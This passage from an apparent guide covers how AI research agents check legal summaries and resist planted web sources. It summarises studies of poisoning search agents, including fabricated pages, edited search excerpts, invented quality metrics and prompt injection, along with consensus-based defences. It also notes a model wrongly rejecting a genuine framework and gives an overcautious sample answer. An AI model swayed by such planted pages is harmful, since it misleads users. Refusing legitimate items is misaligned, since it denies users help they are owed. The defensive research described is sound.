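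There are better reasons to doubt the commercial tools' exact scores. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background that the other tools received. They say the questions themselves were identical, but the paper's example of a matched pair shows two different questions. It has them asking STARA and Lexis+ AI whether a state has rules on alcohol and drugs, and asking Westlaw AI which employers count when a worker is dismissed for gross misconduct. This may only be a misprint.

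Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its answers when the researchers asked 24 of the questions about three states at a time instead of all the states together, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. LexisNexis has since released a new survey feature that, according to UNC Law Library's *Coming Soon* (2026), suggests refinements to the question and returns a table with linked citations. Nobody appears to have tested it on LaborBench.

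STARA missed some rules because it searched only statutes in this test, while the Labor Department's tables also include rules from regulations and administrative interpretations. It therefore couldn't find the rules on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada. Afane and colleagues reasonably point out that these aren't failures of legal reasoning, but an unemployed person in Oregon would still have received a wrong answer. STARA missed other provisions because the keyword filter discarded those with unusual wording before the model could read them.

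Nobody systematically rechecked the questions to which both STARA and the Labor Department answered no. If both missed the same provision, the study counted STARA's wrong answer as correct, so STARA's true accuracy may be somewhat below 92%.

### When an agency simplifies its own rules

The Labor Department's omissions seem to have been accidents. Agencies also leave things out deliberately, because a guide that included every exception would be nearly as hard to read as the law. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call this "simplexity". Their 2017 article of that name found that guides from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, sometimes present disputed law as settled, add the agency's own interpretation, or omit exceptions. Their *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) describes the same problem in online tools such as the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which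 asks taxpayers a series of questions and then gives an answer. A simplified answer can cost the taxpayer money or promise a tax break that the law doesn't allow.

For example, people in the United States can move savings between retirement accounts without paying tax if they follow certain rules, one of which limits some transfers to one a year. The IRS's guide used to apply this limit to each account separately. In *Bobrow v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court held that the statute allows one such transfer a year across all of a person's accounts. The IRS then announced that it would apply the court's reading only to transfers from 2015 onwards, which protected other people who had followed the guide.

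Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake, but a taxpayer misled by a government website usually has no such remedy. In general, the statute determines the tax even if an IRS guide described it wrongly. Under a policy the IRS announced in 2021, a taxpayer who reasonably relied in good faith on one of its published FAQs can avoid some penalties, but still owes the tax.

When a guide conflicts with a statute, an agent should base its answer on the statute but include the guide in the report, with its date and a saved copy. The guide doesn't change what the taxpayer owes, but it may help show that they acted reasonably.

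### Commercial databases that disagree

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a court decision is still good law. It lists later decisions that cite the case and flags any that overruled or criticised it. Citators are summaries too, and they often disagree. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reviews a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 instances in which at least one of three citators recorded that a later decision treated a case negatively. All three agreed on only 53.

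Hellyer also read the decisions to see which citator was right. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* that Shepard's (the Lexis citator) missed or mislabelled 33% of the negative treatments, Westlaw's KeyCite 38%, and Bloomberg's BCite 72%. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a milder label, and one citator did so for three.

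These figures are old, and no one independent seems to have repeated the study. Later comparisons come mostly from vendors. In *Study Confirms Shepard’s® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025), LexisNexis announced that its own citator, Shepard's, had won. Ambrogi describes a test on a single case by a product manager at Filevine, which sells a rival citator. Westlaw listed 28 negative decisions and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41%. If that means 41% of all the decisions on either list, 12 were on both, and a lawyer with only Lexis would have missed 16. The test doesn't show how many of those 16 mattered.

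A better test may come from the non-profit Free Law Project. It is building a free citator and testing it against a benchmark that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped create, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Legal databases also return different results for the same search. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, ran 50 searches in six databases, limiting each search to a set of court decisions that all six held. On average, 40% of the cases in a database's top ten results appeared in no other database's top ten. About 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis's were relevant, compared with around 40% for each of the other four. When Mart repeated one search after three years, seven of Lexis's top ten cases were new, although all seven had been in the database the first time.

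The databases' software has changed a lot since then, so the percentages shouldn't guide anyone's choice of product today. But the study does show that two databases can contain the same law and still give an agent different cases to read. If a case appears in one list but not another, that reflects a difference in ranking and isn't evidence of a dispute about the law.

More recent tests of AI research tools don't give a consistent ranking. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's tool gave false or unsupported answers twice as often as LexisNexis's, in a study that became Magesh, Surani and colleagues' *Hallucination‐Free* (2025). On LaborBench, Lexis+ AI had the higher accuracy but Westlaw AI had the higher F1. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that AI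 tools were more accurate than lawyers on a test of 210 research questions. State surveys were only one of the test's nine question types, so a tool could do well overall and still be bad at them.

### A checking routine

An agent should use a summary to find the law and then answer from the law. Before it opens the provision, it should write down what the provision must say for the answer to be yes. Many of STARA's 44 misreadings involved old rules that remain in a code for historical reasons, and the question hadn't specified whether those counted. Someone disputing a 1999 claim may need the old rule, even though a person claiming benefits today needs only the current one.

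The agent should then open the provision in the current official code and confirm that it belongs to the right state. STARA cited the wrong state's law twice. The appendix to Afane and colleagues' paper also illustrates a Colorado rule with a passage that appears to be from Connecticut, judging by the legislative history printed in it.

Next, the agent should find the words that answer the question and quote them in its notes, because a model can still answer wrongly when it has the right provision. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand and found that the search had returned the right provision for 93% of them, but the model cited it in only 73%. When the model did cite it, the answer was correct 79% of the time. In one mistake, a model reported that Colorado and federal law set different thresholds for who counts as an employer, although both require employing a worker on 20 days, each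 in a different week.

An agent should next check definitions, because two legal terms can sound alike. States normally use a person's wages over four past quarters, called the base period, to decide whether they qualify for unemployment benefits. An "alternative" base period usually counts more recent quarters for people who earned too little in the normal ones. An "extended" base period counts older quarters for people who couldn't work, for example because of an injury. Westlaw AI reported that Indiana has an alternative base period, but the section it cited creates an extended one. A worker who would qualify only if more recent wages counted could wrongly conclude that they're eligible.

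The agent should read the whole section for exceptions and limits, including limits on the exceptions. For example, a Utah provision on benefit overpayments has a special rule for cases in which the agency made the mistake. Under that rule, the person still has to repay the benefits, and the agency loses only the right to recover its legal costs. An agent reading quickly might wrongly report that the person can keep the money.

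Agents should check dates with the same care. One paragraph of Vermont's law requires a person's total wages to be at least one and a half times those of their best quarter, but it applies only to benefit years that began between January 1988 and early March 1993. The next paragraph contains the test that replaced it. If a search returned only the older paragraph, the agent's answer would be more than 30 years out of date.

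The agent also has to look for any regulations or court decisions that affect the provision. Wyoming's statute lets a state commission choose a different base period by regulation, and STARA wrongly treated that power as proof that an alternative existed. If the agent relies on a court decision, it should check it in a citator and read the later cases the citator flags. A later court may have rejected the case on an issue other than the one the researcher cares about, as a guide from Vanderbilt University explains.

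A blank entry in a survey needs more checking than a positive one. About 58% of the original LaborBench answers, roughly 955, were no, and the study found that 135 of those, or one in seven, were wrong. A blank gives the agent no provision to open, so it has to search the state's code itself, using several wordings, and look through the chapter's table of contents. If it still finds nothing, it should report where it looked rather than say that the state has no such rule.

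Checking a single state this way is practical, since STARA takes about 20 minutes to answer five questions about one state's code. Running all 50 states one after another takes nearly 17 hours. A company with staff in three states could have an agent check those three in full and leave the rest of the survey unverified, as long as the report marks which entries the agent checked.

If the provision contradicts the summary, the agent should answer from the provision and mention the discrepancy, since the reader may well have seen the summary. Someone should also report it to the publisher. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Department of Labor's survey lists three staff members who accept corrections.

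## Guarding against planted and forged sources

The gaps in the Labor Department's survey were accidental, and an agent could find them by reading the statutes. Someone who wants to mislead an agent can choose the error, put it where the agent is likely to look, and create other pages that support it.

In March 2026 a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then named it among their top recommendations (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*). An agent looking for conflicting sources might have found none, because honest reviewers had no product to review.

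*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by what they can control. Most studies assume the attacker can only publish new pages. Others consider an attacker who can edit a page that agents already use, such as a forum thread, or insert entries into search results. Some planted pages contain instructions addressed to the AI, an attack called prompt injection. Others contain only false or slanted statements, so software that looks for instructions can't detect them.

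### Tests on search agents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could make a RAG system give a chosen answer 90% of the time by adding five texts per question to a database of millions. But the attacker knew the questions in advance and could write to the database. A research agent is harder to target because it writes its own queries and searches the open web.

Planting text is still possible because agents keep returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source agents by adding about 13 words to the excerpt from a single page in the agents' search results, without changing the real web. In one example, a sentence praising a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin led the agent to recommend it alongside real ones.

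The altered excerpt reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and the final report named the promoted product or business in 22% to 37% of all runs. (The 38% to 51% given in the abstract counts only runs in which the excerpt reached the agent, according to the paper's results.) In a separate test of 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a nonexistent compound. After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of supplement forums acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks.

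In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) replaced some real search results with fabricated pages that promoted a product or service. They tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The table shows how often the agent recommended the promoted product or service.

| Planted pages | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
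|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that looks institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Three that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Three linked by citations | 37.2% | 65.9% | 2.3% | 0% |

The attacks succeeded more often as the number of different-looking sources rose, but not when the same source was repeated, so removing duplicates would have done little to stop them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of the attacks, but it could be too cautious. In a smaller test on add-ons for AI agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine agent framework, in eight of ten cases where nothing had been planted. These models are no longer the latest, so the differences between them matter more than the exact rates.

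Bi and colleagues kept the number of false pages constant and made them increasingly convincing, from unsupported claims to pages with fake ratings, certificates and reports. The ten agents they tested became worse at recognising false evidence as it appeared better supported. Telling the agents to be cautious made them check more, but they rarely withdrew a claim they had already accepted.

An attacker can also influence a comparison without lying about any product. In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues tested planted pages that introduced a made-up measure of quality. The attacker's product became the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports. An agent that only looks for contradictory claims would miss this, because no other source mentions the measure. Agents should take their criteria from the user or a recognised standard, and find out who invented any other criteria they encounter.

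None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested a commercial research product against poisoned web pages from start to finish. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a test would mean publishing false content on the real web. The closest evidence comes from *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, which supplied false documents directly to Gemini Deep Research. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document, and twice as often when given three.

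### Campaigns aimed at AI systems

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the monitoring company NewsGuard found that the network produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than human readers.

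DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the Pravda network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reports researchers' findings that chatbots were citing Russian propaganda. These reports show that propaganda reaches AI systems, but not how often it changes the answer to an ordinary question. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps an organised network on the live web that produces commercial promotion to influence AI answers.

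Grouping pages by origin defends well against a network that republishes other people's articles, but less well against an attacker who writes a different page for each site.

### Answering from each document separately

*SafeSearch* (2025) tested search agents on 300 cases and found that telling an agent to be careful gives only partial protection. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, the research agent DeerFlow adopted a planted false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on its model. Instructing it to verify evidence reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and having another agent check the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With one model, using both defences worked worse than using either alone, possibly because the checking agent searched the same contaminated collection.

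The researchers had kept only false documents that all three models, and two others, identified as misleading when they checked them individually. The agents still adopted their conclusions during longer research, which suggests that checks should be a fixed part of the process.

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, limits how much any one document can affect the answer. Its main version works as follows:

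1. Ask the model the question once for each document, showing it only that document.
2. Discard any reply of "I don't know".
3. Extract the keywords from each remaining answer, counting each word only once per answer.
4. Keep the words that appear in enough answers.
5. Have the model write the final answer from those words, without seeing the documents again.

With the paper's settings for short answers, if ten documents each produce an answer, a word must appear in at least two of those answers to be kept, so one planted page can't add a word that no other answer contains.

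The guarantee is easiest to see for multiple-choice questions, where the program counts votes. Suppose the genuine documents favor one answer by six votes to two. Three planted documents can't overcome that four-vote lead, but four could force a tie.

RobustRAG, a defense developed by Xiang and colleagues, could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions when one document in ten was planted, whatever that document said. Actual attacks did less damage than this worst case. When the researchers planted a false document among the results for questions about recent news, an undefended Mistral model answered 16% correctly, and the same model with RobustRAG answered 72% correctly. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten documents are bad.

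On short-answer questions, the keyword version had little effect on ordinary accuracy. It did worse on longer text because keywords lose detail. Mistral's score for writing biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. The defences took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

RobustRAG also needs documents that each answer the question on their own. None of the true records in the Brindle Components task does, so each would probably produce "I don't know", and the only answer would come from the false review. The threshold falls when few documents answer, so Orison's name would survive. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into simpler ones, which could work here if the agent asked about each certificate and delivery separately.

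### Finding a consistent set of documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts by getting an answer from each document separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and a program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. The language model reads those documents in full and writes the final answer, so ReliabilityRAG loses less detail than RobustRAG.

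If two sets are the same size, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. In the paper's example, two of five documents are malicious. The first, second and third documents form one consistent set, and the first, second and fifth form another. The program picks the set with the third document because that document ranks above the fifth.

The main guarantee applies when at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. The chance of selecting a malicious document then falls towards zero as the number of documents grows, but the theorem doesn't give a specific probability for ten documents. If the checker never makes a mistake, the method selects exactly the honest documents as long as they are a majority, so it could tolerate four malicious documents out of ten.

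The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, when given ten documents. In the attacks, one document contained a prompt injection. Shen and colleagues report similar patterns for false statements.

| Method | No attack | Attack in first result | Attack in tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
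| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG cost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy, compared with about six for RobustRAG.

Comparing every possible set of documents is impractical for large collections, so ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples, favoring documents with higher reliability weights, and looks for agreement among the answers they produce. In the tests, it drew two documents at a time, 20 times, from 50 search results weighted by rank. The last result had about a 2% chance of being drawn, so an attack there rarely mattered. When the attack was in the first result, Mistral's accuracy on the recent-news questions fell from 72% to 54%. Search rank is therefore weak protection against someone who edits a page that already ranks highly.

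Newer defences still look for consensus. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for it in the model's internal calculations, and kept attackers' success rate to 11% or less in tests of two types of attack. Luo and colleagues object that methods like RobustRAG assume that most search results are genuine and cover only one round of searching. A research agent's early reading shapes its later queries, so a planted page could lead it to results that the attacker controls, and the largest consistent set of results might then be entirely false.

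### When the minority is right

A defense that favors the majority can discard a correct source even when nobody has planted anything. If an agent retrieved the statute on appeal deadlines along with the nine outdated guides, RobustRAG would discard the statute's 21-day deadline because no other document gives it. ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine guides and drop the statute, even if the statute ranked first in the search results, because rank only breaks ties. Both guarantees cover malicious documents, so they offer no protection when most honest sources are wrong.

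Other filters have the same weakness. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes one called GRADA, which promotes documents similar to many others and demotes isolated ones. An isolated document might be a forgery, or it might come from the only person who checked the facts. The paper also points out that a collection of accurate documents can pass such filters while presenting only one side of a dispute.

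An agent should therefore use these filters only on reporting sources, after grouping pages that share an origin. It should read the controlling text separately and never let a majority vote override it. It should keep a record of the documents the filters reject. If a rejected document is first-hand, such as a delivery log that contradicts several articles, the agent should investigate it before accepting the majority's answer.

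Exempting official texts from the vote gives attackers a reason to forge them, so the agent needs proof that a text is official.

### Proving where a text came from

The agent should first check the web address. Anyone can register a name that sounds like a government agency under .com or .org, but .gov is reserved for US government bodies. The agent should reach the official site through an address its developer has confirmed, not through a link on a doubtful page. These steps help with pages the agent reads on the official site, but they don't show whether someone altered a PDF from elsewhere.

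A digital signature can show that a file came from its publisher and hasn't been altered. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Examples of Authentication in Federal and State Government Documents* (Coles, 2023) reports that Congress uses signed PDFs, while Minnesota and Iowa have readers upload a document to a secure official website to check its hash. An agent should run these checks with ordinary software rather than rely on a seal or the word "authenticated" on a page, since either is easy to copy.

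Many US states have adopted the same law on this, the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA). The Uniform Law Commission's *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2019) explains that some states publish important legal material only online, which raises the question of how readers can know that nobody has changed it. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the Act requires states to provide a way to check that official electronic texts are unaltered, preserve the texts, and keep them available to the public. Courts presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy.

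By 2017, 16 states and the District of Columbia had enacted UELMA. Later adopters include Iowa in 2019 and Montana, through the Montana Legislature's *An Act Adopting the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2025). *UELMA Enactments*, a list from the American Association of Law Libraries, shows that Colorado includes agency rules that have the effect of law, while its entry for California lists only the state's constitution, statutes and codes. A missing signature on a California regulation is therefore no reason to suspect a forgery.

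A valid signature doesn't show that a law is still in force. The Minnesota Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2014) defines legal material to include the state's statutes and rules "whether or not in effect". A repealed statute can therefore pass a signature check, so the agent still has to find out which version applied on the date in question.

A signature also doesn't show that the text is right. If the editors of the US Code had signed their 1952 edition, the signature would have been valid even though they had wrongly left out the bank insurance provision. The same limit applies to C2PA, a technical standard for attaching signed records of origin to photos, videos and other files. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that how much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer. The agent also has to confirm who the signer is, because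 attackers can remove a file's signed record and attach an altered one, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes.

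## Deciding what to report and when to ask a person

An agent can trace its sources and check their authority, and still have two that disagree when it writes the report. It then has four options.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State one answer | The agent has found why the sources differ, and the other claim would not change what the reader does | BLS replaced its first estimate of October's new jobs with 144,000 |
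| State one answer and disclose the disagreement | The agent has a good reason to prefer one source, but a reputable source contradicts it | The statute gives 21 days for an appeal and several guides give 30 |
| Present the positions side by side | Nothing available settles the matter, or the question has several valid answers | Medical sources disagree about fasting for people with diabetes |
| Escalate | Someone must act on a single answer, and the agent can't settle it or a mistake would be very expensive | Two provisions of the same act contradict each other |

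Identifying the type of conflict usually narrows the choice to two of these options. If the agent has settled on one answer, it should disclose the other when the reader has probably seen it or may already have acted on it. If the answer depends on a fact the user knows, such as when a system first went on sale, the agent should ask the user before involving a reviewer.

### When a review is worth its cost

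Suppose a wrong answer would cost *W*, a human review costs *R*, and the agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering without a review then costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, a review costs *R*. The agent should therefore answer without one only when

*p* > 1 − *R*/*W*

If missing a filing deadline would cost $50,000 and a lawyer would charge $400 to check it, the threshold is 1 − 400/50,000, or 99.2%. Acting without review on an answer that has a 95% chance of being right would cost $2,500 on average, more than six times the lawyer's fee. If the mistake would cost only $2,000, the threshold falls to 80%. *W* should include every consequence of the mistake, such as compensation to customers who relied on the answer, which Air Canada had to pay Moffatt.

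If a reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, the expected cost of a review rises from *R* to *R* + *eW*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *R*/*W*. An error rate of 2% lowers it from 99.2% to 97.2%. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may be wrong nearly as often as the agent, in which case the review isn't worth its cost.

Disclosure also lowers the threshold slightly, because some readers will notice the mistake before it costs them anything. Even if half of them noticed, the average cost of a wrong answer would be $25,000 and the threshold would be 98.4%.

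### Whether models supply usable probabilities

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, which means 99% of the answers it rates at 99% are right. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An error of 0.1 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

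*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general calibration test, reports errors of 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, both now superseded. An average gap of about seven points may be tolerable when the threshold is 80%, but it is too wide to distinguish 99.2% from 95%.

Calibration gets worse when the evidence is wrong or contradictory. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The paper measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to its answer.

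| Pages shown | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Correct page, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |

The models were most overconfident when they saw only the incorrect page, as can happen when an agent stops searching too early. Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. An agent could use this as an easy check by asking the model twice, with the sources in opposite orders, and sending the question for review if the answer changes.

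Han and colleagues also trained a detector to predict which confident answers were wrong. They combined its score with the model's confidence and had the model answer only the best-scoring half of the questions. This raised accuracy over using confidence alone by 10.4 points when the incorrect page came first and by 20.4 points when it was the only page. However, they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, and an agent doesn't know whether the one page it has found is wrong. A detector that had to work across arrangements did worse than confidence alone.

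Asking a model to state its confidence has the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four small open models and found average calibration errors above 0.4. In two of them, which they examined more closely, adding two false passages to a correct one left stated confidence about the same but made calibration much worse. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models on about 2,000 examples, but one of their rules is that a model should fall back on its own memory when passages contradict each other. That rule is a poor fit for a law that changed last month, because the model probably remembers the old version.

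There is less evidence on flagship models. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, the six models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When searching the whole set of documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 answers at 90 or more. Those ratings averaged 98.4, but only 81.4% of the answers were right. Fable 5 did better. Its ratings of 90 or more averaged 93.5, and 88.9% of those answers were right.

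If a mistake would cost $5,000 and a review costs $400, skipping the review is cheaper only when the answer is more than 92% likely to be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of 98.4 is above that threshold and implies an average cost of $80 per unreviewed answer. At the model's actual accuracy in that rating band, the average cost would be $930, more than twice the price of a review.

The documents in this test were distracting rather than contradictory, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong. Under its scoring, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% after a provisional re-scoring, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but the models made many confident mistakes under either scoring.

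*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. It concludes that confidence scores are useful for ranking answers but must be recalibrated before they can be read as probabilities. A company whose lawyers can check only 20 answers a week could sensibly start with the 20 in which the agent was least confident. *DualStake* (2026) notes that calibration in deep research agents has received relatively little attention.

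Another common method is to ask a model the same question several times and treat agreement as confidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven models, none of them current. Before seeing any evidence, DeepSeek-v3 gave the same verdict every time on 93% of claims, and more than a third of those verdicts were wrong. When a model had been consistently wrong, accurate evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model.

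Asking a different model isn't an independent check either. Of the questions that at least one of Sánchez's six models got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more models under the original scoring, and 14% under the revised scoring.

A developer can instead measure how often the agent has been right on similar questions. Fourteen correct answers in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets an 80% threshold. A 99.2% threshold requires 373 in a row, and few companies will have that many checked answers to one kind of question. The agent therefore has reason to ask a person when a mistake would be expensive, unless it has read a controlling text that plainly settles the point and the developer has tested the agent thoroughly on questions of that kind.

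### Two systems that choose what to report

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG for questions that may have several valid answers as well as false ones. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, for example, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist, while a document that gives 1998 is wrong. The system works in rounds:

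1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each document's copy reads the combined answer and either keeps or revises its own.
4. The rounds stop when no copy changes its answer, or after three. The aggregator's last answer is final.

To test MADAM-RAG, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions. On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and comes with about 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used AmbigDocs, where questions have several valid answers, and part of FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and some false evidence. The table compares MADAM-RAG with giving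 the model all the documents at once.

| Model | AmbigDocs | FaithEval | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.2% → 58.2% | 27.3% → 43.1% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2% → 52.7% | 38.5% → 57.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% → 63.0% | 21.0% → 38.5% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG helped a good deal when a question had either several valid answers or some false documents. When it had both, the gain was two to six points, and about two-thirds of the responses were still wrong. The models tested are old, so current ones would probably score higher.

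Reading each document separately protects an answer that appears in only one of them. When one valid answer had a single supporting document and the other had up to three, scores fell by as much as eight points for the model that read everything at once, and by much less for MADAM-RAG. But MADAM-RAG takes a lot of computation, with up to 18 model calls for five documents and three rounds. It also doesn't give a statute any special standing.

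*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) introduces a method that measures the conflict among sources and uses the result to choose a response. A small model first reads each passage and scores how strongly the passage supports each candidate answer. If there are *M* candidates and a passage's scores add up to *E*, the belief assigned to each answer is its score divided by *E* + *M*. The passage's uncertainty is *M*/(*E* + *M*), which is close to 1 when the passage provides little evidence.

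The system then combines the passages one at a time. It multiplies the two uncertainties together to get *h*. It also multiplies each belief on one side by the beliefs in different answers on the other, and adds up the products to get the conflict, *K*. The combined uncertainty is

*h* + 0.6*K*

and the candidate answers share the rest according to their support. If the final uncertainty is below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65 it reports the disagreement, and at 0.65 or above it declines to give a definite answer.

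Suppose one passage scores 8 for a 21-day appeal period and another scores 8 for 30 days. The system assigns each passage's answer a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the combined uncertainty is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42, so the system reports the disagreement. If both passages supported 21 days, the combined uncertainty would be 0.04 and the system would answer directly.

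The order in which the system combines passages affects the result more than it should. With a third passage that also scores 8 for 21 days, the uncertainty is 0.47 if the 30-day passage comes last, and the reader learns of the disagreement. If the 30-day passage comes first or second, the uncertainty is 0.22 and the system answers "21 days" without a warning.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence. They compared it with other systems, including Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of what it retrieves before answering.

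| System | Responses with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Acknowledged the conflict without overcommitting | Declined to answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 0.245 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% | 0.154 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 0.122 |

The third column's measure, which the paper calls "conflict resolution", doesn't show whether the system identified the right source. On ordinary questions, EvidentialRAG was about as accurate as Corrective RAG. Oddly, raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 made the system decline less often, 28.4% of the time, yet unsupported claims also fell, to 32.1%. A developer should therefore test the thresholds on local questions before adopting them.

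EvidentialRAG treats every passage as equally reliable, and its calibration error is much too large for a 99.2% threshold. Hossain and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds and handing over to a person when the stakes are high. The middle response is the most useful part for a compliance agent because it lets ordinary software make the model mention a conflict.

### A disclosure the reader can use

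Suppose a warehouse company in the invented state of Northmark asks how long it must keep its forklift inspection records. A good answer could read:

> Section 14(2) of the Workplace Equipment Act, as amended from 1 July 2026, requires each inspection record to be kept for five years. For inspections before that date, section 30 keeps the old three-year period. The Labour Department's March 2025 guide gives three years, probably because it describes section 14(2) before the amendment. We checked both texts on 4 December 2026.

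The instruction comes first, so a hurried reader can stop there. The next sentence gives the controlling text. Readers who have seen the guide learn why it differs, and "probably" is needed because the agent inferred the reason from the dates. The company learns from the last sentence what would change the answer. The words of section 14(2) should appear beside it.

An agent that stopped at the guide might write:

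> Northmark employers must keep forklift inspection records for three years, according to the Labour Department.

The citation would be accurate, but the company would destroy its new records two years too early. An overcautious agent might write:

> Sources differ on whether employers must keep forklift inspection records for three years or five. Requirements can change, so you may wish to consult a lawyer.

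All of this is true, but it leaves out that one of the sources is the law. The reader would have to repeat the research to find that out.

If the agent couldn't open the Act, it should say so and give both periods. It could also suggest keeping the records for five years until someone checks, since that would satisfy either rule unless a privacy law requires earlier deletion.

### Whether disclosure does more harm than good

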